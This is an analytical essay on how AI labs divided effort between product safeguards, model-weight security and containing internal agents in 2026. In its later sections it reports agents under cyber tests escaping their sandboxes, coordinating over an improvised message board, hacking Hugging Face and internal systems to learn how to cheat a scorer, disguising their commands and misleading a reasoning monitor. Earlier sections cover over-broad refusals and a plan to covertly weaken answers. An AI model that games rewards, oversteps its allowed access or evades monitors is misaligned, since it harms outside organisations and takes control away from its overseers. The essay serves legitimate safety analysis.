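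The day after launch, asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz called the range of affected biology questions "sometimes comically" broad, but he still thought Fable 5 was obviously the best model.

A different restriction caused the angriest reaction. Anthropic planned to make Fable 5 less effective, without telling users, when they seemed to be asking for help developing a frontier language model. Willison (2026), in *10th June 2026*, quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics, including AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic (Fortune, 2026), objected that researchers could no longer trust the answers they got. Within about a day, Anthropic apologised and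 replaced the hidden restriction with a visible switch to Opus 4.8.

This restriction makes safety effort harder to count. Anthropic justified it partly as a way to avoid speeding up developers who break its terms of service, but it would also have hindered competitors. Fable 5.1's stronger measures against distillation, the practice of copying a model's abilities by collecting its answers, are similarly hard to classify. Anthropic considers distillation a safety risk because the copy may lack safeguards, but it could also lose customers to a cheaper imitation.

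Refusals also made Fable 5 look worse in comparisons. Several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate it because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 60.9%. A company that cared only about publicity would be reluctant to give up five points on a benchmark its customers read.

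After Anthropic added a classifier in June to satisfy government officials, its safeguards flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests than before. Anthropic later loosened its safeguards. In August it rewrote the biology classifier's constitution with help from experts and retrained it, which cut switches to the weaker model on biology questions by about 85%. In September it cut interruptions from the cyber safeguards by about 60% per session for users of Claude Code, its coding tool.

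Part of the September improvement came from a rule change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, but not to write exploits for them. Finding vulnerabilities was most of what had prompted the June export controls. The change is consistent with Anthropic's view at the time that defenders gain more than attackers from finding flaws. A falling refusal rate can therefore reflect a more accurate classifier, a more permissive policy, or both.

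Customers had been asking for the change. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests among AI models, as saying that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. One founder's account can't show how much business Anthropic lost, and he may benefit when customers spread their requests among several models. Still, his account fits the worked example of a lab seeking outside credit, in which lost sales cancelled part of the credit for product safeguards.

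### Astra and the case against cheap publicity

On the day Anthropic announced looser safeguards, OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, a user may have to review an action before the agent continues. For customers who connect their own software to the model, the task stops instead. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic fight for safety crown* (2026) points out that both companies were preparing to sell shares and had to reassure investors and governments at the same time.

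A warning like this also lets OpenAI publicise its caution to officials. But OpenAI did delay parts of Astra's development and release by several weeks while it strengthened protections against cyber misuse and unauthorised actions by the model. After the launch on September 3, it monitored every customer task in which Astra used tools, at what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls "significant compute cost". OpenAI didn't give the amount, so outsiders can't compare it with the under 1% estimated for Anthropic's classifiers.

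Whether refusals cost a lab money overall depends on what it would have done without them. The refusals lost Anthropic some goodwill and probably some sales compared with selling Fable 5 unguarded, but they let it start selling weeks or months earlier than if it had held the model back until it had better classifiers. Holding the model back is closer to the alternative Anthropic described, and the earlier sales give the company a strong commercial reason to staff safeguard work before a launch. Even without press scrutiny, that could explain why it moved people from other teams onto cyber safeguards in the month before Fable 5 came out.

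After the launch, much of the work was making the safeguards less annoying. Rewriting the biology classifier to allow questions about lab results helps patients and doctors, and it keeps customers from leaving. It adds little protection against weapons, though a lab may find it easier to keep a safeguard that its customers tolerate. A count of staff working on product safeguards would include the people who did this work, so a larger team doesn't necessarily provide proportionately more safety.

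OpenAI's product and internal safety work can also be closely connected. The system that monitors Astra's customers resembles the one OpenAI uses on its own agents, with classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions and stop anything that looks unauthorised. In the weeks before the delayed launch, while under heavy pressure to make the product safe, OpenAI also strengthened its internal controls by isolating Astra's development more strictly and encrypting saved copies of the model.

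## How well model weights are protected against theft

Anthropic has published how often testers got past its classifiers, but no lab appears to have published a comparable result for attempts to steal its weights. Outsiders have to judge weight security from the controls companies describe, publicly known breaches, and guesses by people who have worked in the field. Most of these sources use RAND's scale, so what "SL3" or "SL4" means depends on how RAND built the scale.

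### How RAND built its scale

For its 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. From the interviews and published cases, it listed 38 ways to steal weights, such as guessing passwords, bribing staff or breaking in with guns. It sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources. The experts helped rate how feasible each method was for each class, on a scale from 1 to 5.

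Each class of attacker has a matching security level, and a defence generally first appears at the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use the method it blocks. Eight of the 38 attack methods were probably feasible only for states and similarly capable groups, so a company that worries mainly about criminals may never prepare for them.

| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Examples of what RAND adds at this level | Independent layers of security |
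|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs, fairly frequent software updates | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making untargeted or moderate attempts | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews | Not specified |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software for using weights without copying them, approval by several people, decoys, an elite outside team that tries to break in | 2 |
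| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, chips that protect weights during use, integrity tests for staff, vetting of investors | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for weights outside production, supervised access for everyone, very few trusted suppliers | 8 |

From SL3 upwards, a company has to assume that an attacker may already be inside. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report, explained why this is hard in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. Suppose 50 employees can copy the weights, and the company is 98% sure that each one won't leak them. If their decisions are independent, the chance of a leak is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. With only ten such employees, it would be about 18%.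 Some of RAND's experts insisted on limiting access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

SL4 is a bigger change because states can stockpile software flaws that nobody else knows about. A company at SL4 therefore can't rely on ordinary software or general-purpose hardware at the points that matter most, and may have to rebuild parts of its data centres.

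In the summary of its report, RAND gave five years as an example of how long the measures still missing for SL5 might take. It expected companies to need help from the national security community. In an essay for IFP, an American think tank, Nevo described what that help could include. The government has anti-tampering technology that it has sometimes kept from industry, and its spy agencies could test a lab's defences using methods that commercial testers can't copy. Stricter background checks might require changes to employment law. He estimated that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars.

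Engineers have since started on the designs. In May, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of a standard for data centres, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026). In August, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) described a facility for running trained models at SL5, with strictly separated systems and one-way data links. A lab would still need an equally secure place to train the models.

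RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but the upper levels are less certain. Some experts thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

### Three estimates and very little evidence

In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish guessed that most labs were between SL2 and SL3. When he worked on security at Anthropic in 2022, the team consisted of two part-time people. By the time of the talk it had a few dozen, and Anthropic planned to double it soon. The security team grew while Anthropic was also building up its product business.

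In August 2025, Stein-Perlman estimated in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that OpenAI was slightly above SL2, and he believed Google DeepMind's claim that it had reached SL2. By June 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the frontier companies at broadly SL3, but gave no evidence for that rating.

Taken at face value, the estimates show the labs moving up by at most one level in more than two years. That conclusion is shaky because three people made the estimates, possibly using different standards, and none cited an independent test. RAND also warned that deciding which real systems meet a level is difficult and controversial, and said its lists of measures weren't a compliance standard.

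A single number can also hide a serious gap. RAND stressed that strong protection against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weak protection against another. A company with excellent network security can still lose its weights to a bribed technician, or to someone who finds a forgotten copy on a less secure server. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk *Security* said labs sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own machines, including laptops, though she expected this to become rarer. A lab that did this would fail RAND's test for SL2, however well it protected its data centres.

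The absence of a known theft from the leading labs isn't very reassuring. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the best models of its time leaked permanently. Those leaks became known because the models appeared in public, whereas a spy agency would keep its copy secret. RAND also notes that intrusions by the most capable groups usually go undiscovered for years. Ladish said in 2024 that he expected states had already stolen model weights.

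### What the companies disclose

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described ten security controls, several of which restrict the movement of data. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems, separates those systems from less sensitive ones, and prevents anyone from saving weights to storage outside its control. The speed limit slows theft because weights are large files. At one megabyte per second (an invented figure, since Anthropic doesn't publish its limit), a thief would need about 12 days to copy one terabyte, and the security team might notice in that time. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would fail to stop theft and would hinder legitimate work.

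Other controls restrict access. Two of them, approval by a second employee and the approved-software rule, were in Anthropic's 2024 plans. Staff also need a physical security key and an approved company device, and people with special privileges must log in again every hour. Anthropic rejects sensitive commands from unapproved network locations, even if the sender has a valid password. A central system monitors for unusual activity.

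Some of Anthropic's measures go beyond SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out that the approved-software rule is an SL4 measure, and that the limits on outbound data are a step towards SL4, which would require hardware to enforce them. But Anthropic said it didn't claim to stop state programmes that specifically target it, about ten non-state groups with similar abilities, or insiders who have or can request access to systems that process model weights. SL3 is supposed to stop disloyal insiders. Describing Anthropic's security as "roughly SL3" therefore leaves out that it has some SL4 measures and doesn't claim to meet all of SL3.

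As with the hospitals' security tools, a list of ten controls can't show whether staff routinely get around some of them.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have disclosed less. According to Stein-Perlman, OpenAI said in 2025 that it had "sufficiently minimized" the risk, but didn't say which attackers it could stop. *Closing the AI Security Gap* mentions some evidence that OpenAI has since taken steps similar to Anthropic's, with fewer public details. Google DeepMind named a security level, SL2, so readers can tell that it doesn't claim protection above that level. Stein-Perlman found the claim completely believable but considered SL2 too low, because he thought models with dangerous biology skills needed SL3.

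xAI made the boldest claim, saying its security was good enough to stop a motivated thief without state backing. Stein-Perlman considered this very implausible, since even Google didn't claim as much. On the day xAI made the claim, reporters revealed that it had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of users' conversations with its chatbot. Although the accident exposed customer records rather than weights, it cast some doubt on xAI's claim.

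A company gains little from being candid about how well it protects model weights. Anthropic published a list of attackers that critics could object to, while OpenAI disclosed almost nothing for them to examine. Ranking the labs by the number of weaknesses they admit would therefore be a mistake.

### The insiders Anthropic excluded in May 2025

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated both parts of ASL-3, its stronger standard for product safeguards and weight security. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company's previous best model, hadn't needed these protections, but the company had prepared them because it expected a later model would.

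Eight days before the launch, Anthropic changed a footnote in its safety framework so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic uses the term for anyone, regardless of skill, who has ongoing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. It hasn't said how many people that is. It could be a small infrastructure team or a large share of the technical staff.

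Stein-Perlman presumed that Anthropic narrowed the standard because it couldn't meet the old one. He also argued that the exclusion weakens the protection against outsiders. Criminal groups often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that can't stop many of its own staff from stealing the weights may not be able to stop a hacker posing as one of them.

Anthropic called the change a minor revision. It said that at this level it was guarding against the risk of a model helping people with basic technical training make weapons, and that theft contributed little to that risk. It also argued that the danger from a model able to do a junior AI researcher's job didn't depend on theft.

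The argument about weapons is reasonable but incomplete. An amateur who needs a chatbot's help with biology is unlikely to steal a model's weights, but Stein-Perlman notes that a more capable thief could steal them and then sell, publish or mishandle them, and the amateur could get them that way. The argument about research seems weaker, because a rival with a stolen copy could speed up its own work, which would leave the original developer less time to be careful.

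Anthropic's controls partly protect against hackers. A criminal with an employee's password would still need her security key, an approved device and an approved network location. These barriers are much less effective against the employee herself, who has all three. They are also less effective against malicious code on her laptop, although the approved-software rule should block some of it. Anthropic could therefore be better protected against impostors than against real insiders, as it claims, but the difference may be small.

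The timing looks bad, but no earlier release had required ASL-3, so Anthropic seems to have lowered the requirement before it applied rather than broken it. Anthropic may also try to stop attackers who are outside the standard's scope. Nobody outside the company can tell whether its security met the older wording on May 13.

Both halves of ASL-3 had to be ready for the same launch, which matters for the question of crowding out. Anthropic made the security half easier to meet just before the deadline. If it did so because the security work wasn't finished, it put the launch date ahead of security. That would be evidence of commercial pressure, but not evidence that engineers had left security to build classifiers. Anthropic could also have decided that controls on its own researchers would take up too much research time to be justified by the risk at this level. The exclusion was still there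 in February 2026, so it wasn't a temporary measure for one launch.

### Anthropic's lapses in March and April 2026

*Closing the AI Security Gap* describes three lapses at Anthropic in two months as "blunders" that show weak basic security. It reports no theft of weights in any of them.

In March, Anthropic misconfigured the content management system it used for publishing, which made information about Claude Mythos Preview public before the company intended. That system holds articles and drafts, and should have no route to the model weights. The mistake is some evidence of how carefully Anthropic checks its settings. RAND calls for monitoring such settings from SL2 upwards, but this incident doesn't show whether Anthropic monitors the servers that hold its models.

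Later that month, again without any skilled attacker involved, Anthropic accidentally exposed the private source code of Claude Code, its coding tool. The code may help someone find flaws in the tool, but it doesn't contain the model, which runs on Anthropic's servers.

The April breach was more serious. An unauthorised group used access that Anthropic had given to an outside contractor to reach Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, its programme for sharing the model with selected organisations. The group could send the model requests, but when access ended they would have kept only its answers, not a copy of its weights. However, Anthropic was relying on a short list of approved users to keep the model's hacking skills from people who might misuse them, and the group gained access without being on that list.

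This breach is hard to place in a comparison of the three kinds of safeguard. Checking who may use a released model is a product safeguard, so this breach, the worst of the lapses, partly counts against the side that labs supposedly favour. It also matters for weight security, because thieves can reach weights through contractors. RAND lists suppliers among the routes to the weights, and at SL3 a company's suppliers should be about as secure as the company itself.

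These lapses are in some tension with the SL3 rating in the same essay, since a company at SL3 has put all the SL1 and SL2 measures in place. If the lapses show that Anthropic neglects basics such as checking its settings, SL3 is too generous. If they happened in systems unrelated to the weights, they neither affect the rating nor give good evidence that the weights are at risk. I expect the answer to vary from system to system, which is another reason to distrust a single rating.

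The lapses also don't show that Anthropic is less secure than its competitors. A hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology. Companies don't have to announce every intrusion, and outsiders hear mainly about the ones that expose something publicly.

### Are the plans for misuse more credible than the plans for security?

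Stein-Perlman argued in 2025 that the labs had a believable plan to stop misuse by customers, which was to keep improving their existing classifiers. He saw no similar plan to stop states from stealing model weights. Anthropic had promised that its next security standard would protect against states, but he considered this little better than asking for trust. Google DeepMind had planned only up to SL4, OpenAI intended to write a stricter standard later, and xAI hadn't said anything about future security.

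He expected the labs to abandon their more ambitious plans because strong security is expensive. Anthropic's rewrite of its framework six months later, which kept SL4 only as a recommendation to the industry, fits that prediction. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap still sets dated goals for security improvements, but none of them commits the company to stopping a state from stealing its weights.

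The comparison is a little unfair to the security teams, because the two plans face different opponents. Classifiers mostly have to stop patient people with an account, while Stein-Perlman wants weight security to stop the world's best intelligence agencies. The difference is smaller when both face the same opponent, such as a criminal group that wants help with a biological weapon. He thought Anthropic's security would be adequate against such a group if the company's claims were true. Product safeguards can also fail unnoticed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that document, mentions a gap in Anthropic's classifiers that lasted eleven months before the company found it.

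States also have far more resources than corporate security teams. RAND cites a US defence budget of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and a statement by the FBI's director implying that China had more than 175,000 hackers. A state can spend years preparing a method of attack and then use it on many targets, so each additional break-in requires fairly few extra resources.

Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget, though he said the guess was rough. For Anthropic, a third of operating costs in the first half of 2026 would have been around $5.7 billion, well over what it spent on all its personnel. Slower research may be a bigger problem than the expense. At SL5, a researcher who wanted to examine a model's weights directly would work under supervision in a sealed facility, with no internet connection and no phone. Someone who runs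 dozens of small experiments a day would complete far fewer under these conditions.

A company that accepted this alone would fall behind competitors that didn't. It might also fail to stop the technology from spreading, because a state could steal a similar model from the competitor with the weakest security. Nevo makes the same argument in his essay for IFP, and adds that labs bear only part of the harm of a theft, as in Gordon and Loeb's model. Stein-Perlman agrees that no company should move to SL5 on its own. He thinks a lab should stay well ahead of its competitors on security, say openly that its security is inadequate because of the race, and try to get the others to improve together.

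The difficulty of stopping states excuses a lab for not being at SL5, but not for lacking specific plans or leaving gaps at the lower levels. In 2024, RAND listed eight urgent measures that frontier labs hadn't fully put in place, including insider threat programmes and fewer people with access to the weights. RAND thought most of them were feasible within about a year, and they required no state help or new science. A lab that still hadn't finished them in 2026 would have a hard time blaming the delay on state attackers' resources.

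Cutting back on refusals wouldn't solve the problem either, since the worst burdens of SL4 and SL5 fall on research. Some product safeguards also protect the same secrets. In September 2026, US agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of large-scale distillation of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). RAND includes distillation among its 38 attack methods. Distillation works through ordinary use of the model, so even a perfectly sealed data centre wouldn't prevent it. Account checks and customer monitoring are among the main defences. RAND has also counted 44 possible methods of attack on research know-how.

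### Stricter security for the riskiest internal models

SL4 protection is roughly good enough to stop standard state operations. If it is too costly for everything a lab does, the lab could apply it to fewer models. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes that labs start with internal models that pose more risk than their best public model. Other models would stay at the current level for now, and the lab could learn from the stricter set-up before extending it.

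A lab would first have to list all its internal models. Besides unreleased models, these include helpful-only versions, models trained to deceive or misbehave so that researchers can study the behaviour, and versions tuned to be as dangerous as possible in order to find the limits of their abilities. An automated process would then pick out the models that need a full risk assessment, based on what each one can do, what systems it can reach, and what a thief could do with it. A lab may not currently test some of these models for dangerous capabilities because it has no plans to release them. Anthropic took a first step in February by publishing a list of its models by category.

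The proposal is much stronger for some of these models than for others. A helpful-only version of a public model is only slightly more useful to a thief than the public version, since anyone with the public version's weights can train the refusals away. Ladish's research group did this to Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. Putting the helpful-only copy in a vault while the ordinary copy stays at SL3 would add very little protection against theft, though it could still stop employees from misusing the helpful-only copy.

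The extra protection would be much more valuable for a model that is well ahead of any model on sale, as Claude Mythos Preview was before its announcement. But a lab's researchers want to use its newest model more than any other, so the strictest controls would slow down the work the company cares about most. To address this, the essay suggests asking staff which controls they could tolerate before designing the system.

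## Incidents with AI agents inside the labs

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers disclosed that agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers. The companies then had to explain which safeguards had been running and which hadn't, so these incidents are the best public evidence about internal agent containment. Like case reports in medicine, they can reveal a danger and suggest a cause, but they can't show how common the problem is.

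### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, in sandboxes that were supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that would normally block such work. In its technical report of August 26, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol. According to CyberScoop, only a small number of staff used the research model, which OpenAI never meant to release.

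The first signs appeared during training on May 12, when an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note asking for it in a software storage system that other agents could reach. More agents left notes, and the system became an unplanned message board. By May 26, some agents had also reached the internet without permission. Around that time, an internal team noticed both the message board and the internet access.

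On June 27, a security tool alerted OpenAI to agents scanning its research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the storage system to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

A week later, the agents' activity overloaded the storage system. Responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it, so they took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. The leaders of the response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance, although two groups of colleagues had already seen it. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7.

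The agents were back on the internet by July 8 and set up a new message board the same day. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but believed an automated scorer would check how they got them, although OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check. They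 attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool the scorer.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. On July 19, OpenAI received another alert, this time about agents breaking into its own infrastructure. The agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. Responders connected the two intrusions on July 20, and OpenAI announced its involvement the next day. On July 25, it stopped all training and use of the research model and the models derived from it. Four days later, it shut down another saved version from the same family, which it had missed.

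About eight weeks passed between the first sightings in late May and the discovery on July 20. OpenAI had a working alarm for part of that time, and people looked at what it found. The June 27 failure was a failure of judgement or authority, and a larger security team might not have decided differently.

### Product safeguards that were missing from the tests

OpenAI found that research workloads often ran without the safeguards it uses in products. It then tested what those safeguards would have done in July.

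| Safeguard | During the July evaluations | Result of OpenAI's later test |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers for dangerous cyber work | Switched off | Would have flagged the agents' high-risk ExploitGym outputs as unsafe |
| Product instructions and surrounding software | Simpler research versions | Cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure to under 1% of the baseline, in preliminary tests |
| A second model that reviews risky actions before they run | Not in use | Would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested |
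| Monitoring of the reasoning a model writes out as it works | Not in use for these evaluations | The version running in August would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach |

These are the company's own retrospective tests. Wijk and colleagues didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking its claims was outside the scope of their investigation.

The classifier result is less impressive than it sounds. ExploitGym requires a model to write exploits, so a cyber classifier should flag an agent that is doing exactly what OpenAI told it to do. If the classifier flags every serious attempt, its flags can't identify the agents that have left the test. OpenAI also couldn't have run the test with blocking switched on.

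The product instructions work better because they make the model less likely to attack systems outside its task. If the same reduction had applied to the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, fewer than seven would have taken part. The real effect is hard to predict because the agents recruited one another. Seven agents might have been too few to organise anything, but even one might have succeeded alone.

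The monitoring result is the most relevant to the question of neglect. A monitor that alerts staff when an agent leaves its task doesn't interfere with testing how well the agent can hack. OpenAI already had the technology, since it was monitoring many of its training runs and a significant majority of its internal coding agents. Extending it to dangerous cyber tests of an unreleased model seems like an obvious priority.

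There are reasons to doubt that the monitor would have worked so well, though. OpenAI improved its monitoring for the investigation using what it had learned from the incident, and the next escape may look different. The agents also experimented with disguising their actions. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors use. An alert also only helps if somebody acts on it, which didn't happen in June.

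### How OpenAI shifted its effort

OpenAI responded by moving people, computing power and authority towards its internal systems. It began putting high-risk agents behind two independent layers of network isolation. It now requires reasoning monitors whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol undergoes reinforcement learning or evaluation with tools. For models in Astra's class, the requirement covers all tool use.

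The most severe alerts now reach staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, the on-call staff who decided on June 27 that they didn't need to stop the run would have needed a reason to let it continue. OpenAI is also specifying which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. These changes require few staff or chips, but they give security engineers power over researchers' experiments.

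It is harder to tell how much of the shift the incident caused. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI described the new safeguards as "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The company had separately determined that Astra posed a Critical cybersecurity risk, which required stronger protection anyway.

OpenAI acknowledges significant costs and delays to frontier research, so at least some of the resources for this work came from research. It hasn't said which teams the redirected staff came from. If they had come from product safeguards, that would suggest a fixed pool of safety workers, but OpenAI was also strengthening Astra's product safeguards in the same weeks, so internal security and product safeguards both grew while model development slowed.

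The new controls didn't prevent another escape. OpenAI disclosed it in late September and paused training for the second time in three months, according to *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), a Fortune report on warnings from two AI policy researchers.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. It first scanned about 141,000 test transcripts and reported three incidents on July 30. In August, while collecting material for METR, it found a fourth incident among transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

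The worst incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it realised they were real. In the fourth incident, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

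All four incidents happened in cyber tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. Anthropic had switched off the cyber safeguards that would have led to refusals, as is standard in such tests. Unlike OpenAI's agents, these models didn't have to get past a barrier to reach the internet.

Monitoring was weak too. Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The runs each lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so a live monitor would have had plenty of time to intervene. Anthropic concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several.

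The same document describes a large reassignment of staff that had already happened. In early April, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to harden defences, which took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. Roughly 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers moved to safeguards and security. Product teams paused most new features. If Anthropic had about 3,100 employees that spring, as steady growth would imply, the 150 engineers were about 5% of the company.

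Anthropic moved staff from products to security only weeks before it doubled its cyber safeguards team for the launch of Fable 5, which is nearly the opposite of crowding out. Some people may have moved from security to safeguards, since most teams had finished their security work by early summer, but Anthropic hasn't published figures on this. Even a big internal security programme can leave gaps, and Anthropic admits that its programme "missed" evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

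Anthropic also tested which of its safeguards would have caught the first three incidents. Its new live monitors catch such behaviour reliably. Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three incidents, and the classifiers that block dangerous actions in Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two. But a new monitor that reviews the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor accepted this. That makes OpenAI's result for a similar monitor look less reliable, since a model can mislead a monitor without tampering with logs.

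### Meta, Google and a tester with nothing to sell

A Meta model reached another company's systems through a misconfiguration at an outside testing firm, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. Meta's case therefore resembles Anthropic's more than OpenAI's. Google confirmed in September that its models had also entered real companies' systems during tests (The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026).

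The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had a similar failure. In this case the testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that agents using OpenAI's models also took such actions. The institute has no customers to protect from harmful answers and no product launch to staff, so this kind of failure can happen without pressure to build refusals. That pressure could still have made things worse at the companies.

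### Was it neglect?

Mehta (2026) argues in *Out of Bounds*, an analysis for the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies, that the Hugging Face incident exposes deep flaws in frontier labs' security practices and in AI regulation. The recommendations include enforceable containment standards and mandatory reporting of testing breaches, according to a summary by Observatorio Global UDLAP.

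Two researchers at GovAI, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, gave a related warning at a briefing in September. Chan told reporters that models inside the labs often haven't gone through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He thought that running models with cyber safeguards off and doing too little red-teaming was potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents, though Gioino notes that he didn't name a specific incident.

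The evidence for neglect is strongest where a lab already had a suitable control and didn't use it. OpenAI had reasoning monitors but didn't apply them to these evaluations. Anthropic could have checked that a test environment was offline before starting a run. Security experts told Axios that the incidents came from preventable weaknesses in environments that people had built (*Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking*, 2026). *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports experts' view that familiar security measures can largely control the risks.

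The labs' best defence for switching off refusals is that refusals would have hidden the abilities they were testing. A lab that left them on as a precaution could release a model it had underestimated.

But this explains only the missing refusals. The practices Anthropic now asks of outside testers include a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default, a configuration check before every evaluation, clear limits in the prompt and live monitoring. All of these can be used with refusals switched off, and Anthropic resumed its cyber tests with them in place within about a month of its first disclosure. Because the work took only weeks, their earlier absence looks more like a result of priorities than of unsolved engineering. Anthropic did have to pause the tests to add them, though, and a company can justify a pause much more easily after an incident.

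OpenAI compares well with Anthropic on isolation but worse on everything else. It had tested its sandbox, and the agents got out through previously unknown flaws. But it then had several weeks of warnings, whereas nothing suggests that Anthropic knew of its incidents before it looked for them.

### Cotra's argument that containment will lose

Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the three outside investigators, told Axios that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle" (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). Even if a lab strengthens its sandboxes, she argued, its agents will be much more capable in six months, and if they have the same motivations, they will search just as hard for the remaining holes. She wants labs, researchers and governments to develop the science and the minimum standards needed to produce models that aren't motivated to cheat.

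OpenAI's investigation supports the part of her argument about motivation. Its agents sometimes earned rewards in training for getting around the limits of a task. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software found a way to reach the original, copied it and received full credit. OpenAI found that this kind of probing increased during a training run that contributed to the research model. The impossible tasks in ExploitGym then gave the agents a reason to try it. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among them.

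To test the idea, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. It behaved worse than the same model before that training and worse than several of Anthropic's public models. This is good evidence that flawed training can cause such behaviour, though Anthropic doesn't believe it was the only cause of its own incidents.

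Anthropic also revised its account of those incidents. In July it considered them closer to operational failures, because Claude kept describing the internet as simulated. By September it had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that belief and that the models were reckless. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Better training therefore seems to help, but 30% is far too high to rely on training alone.

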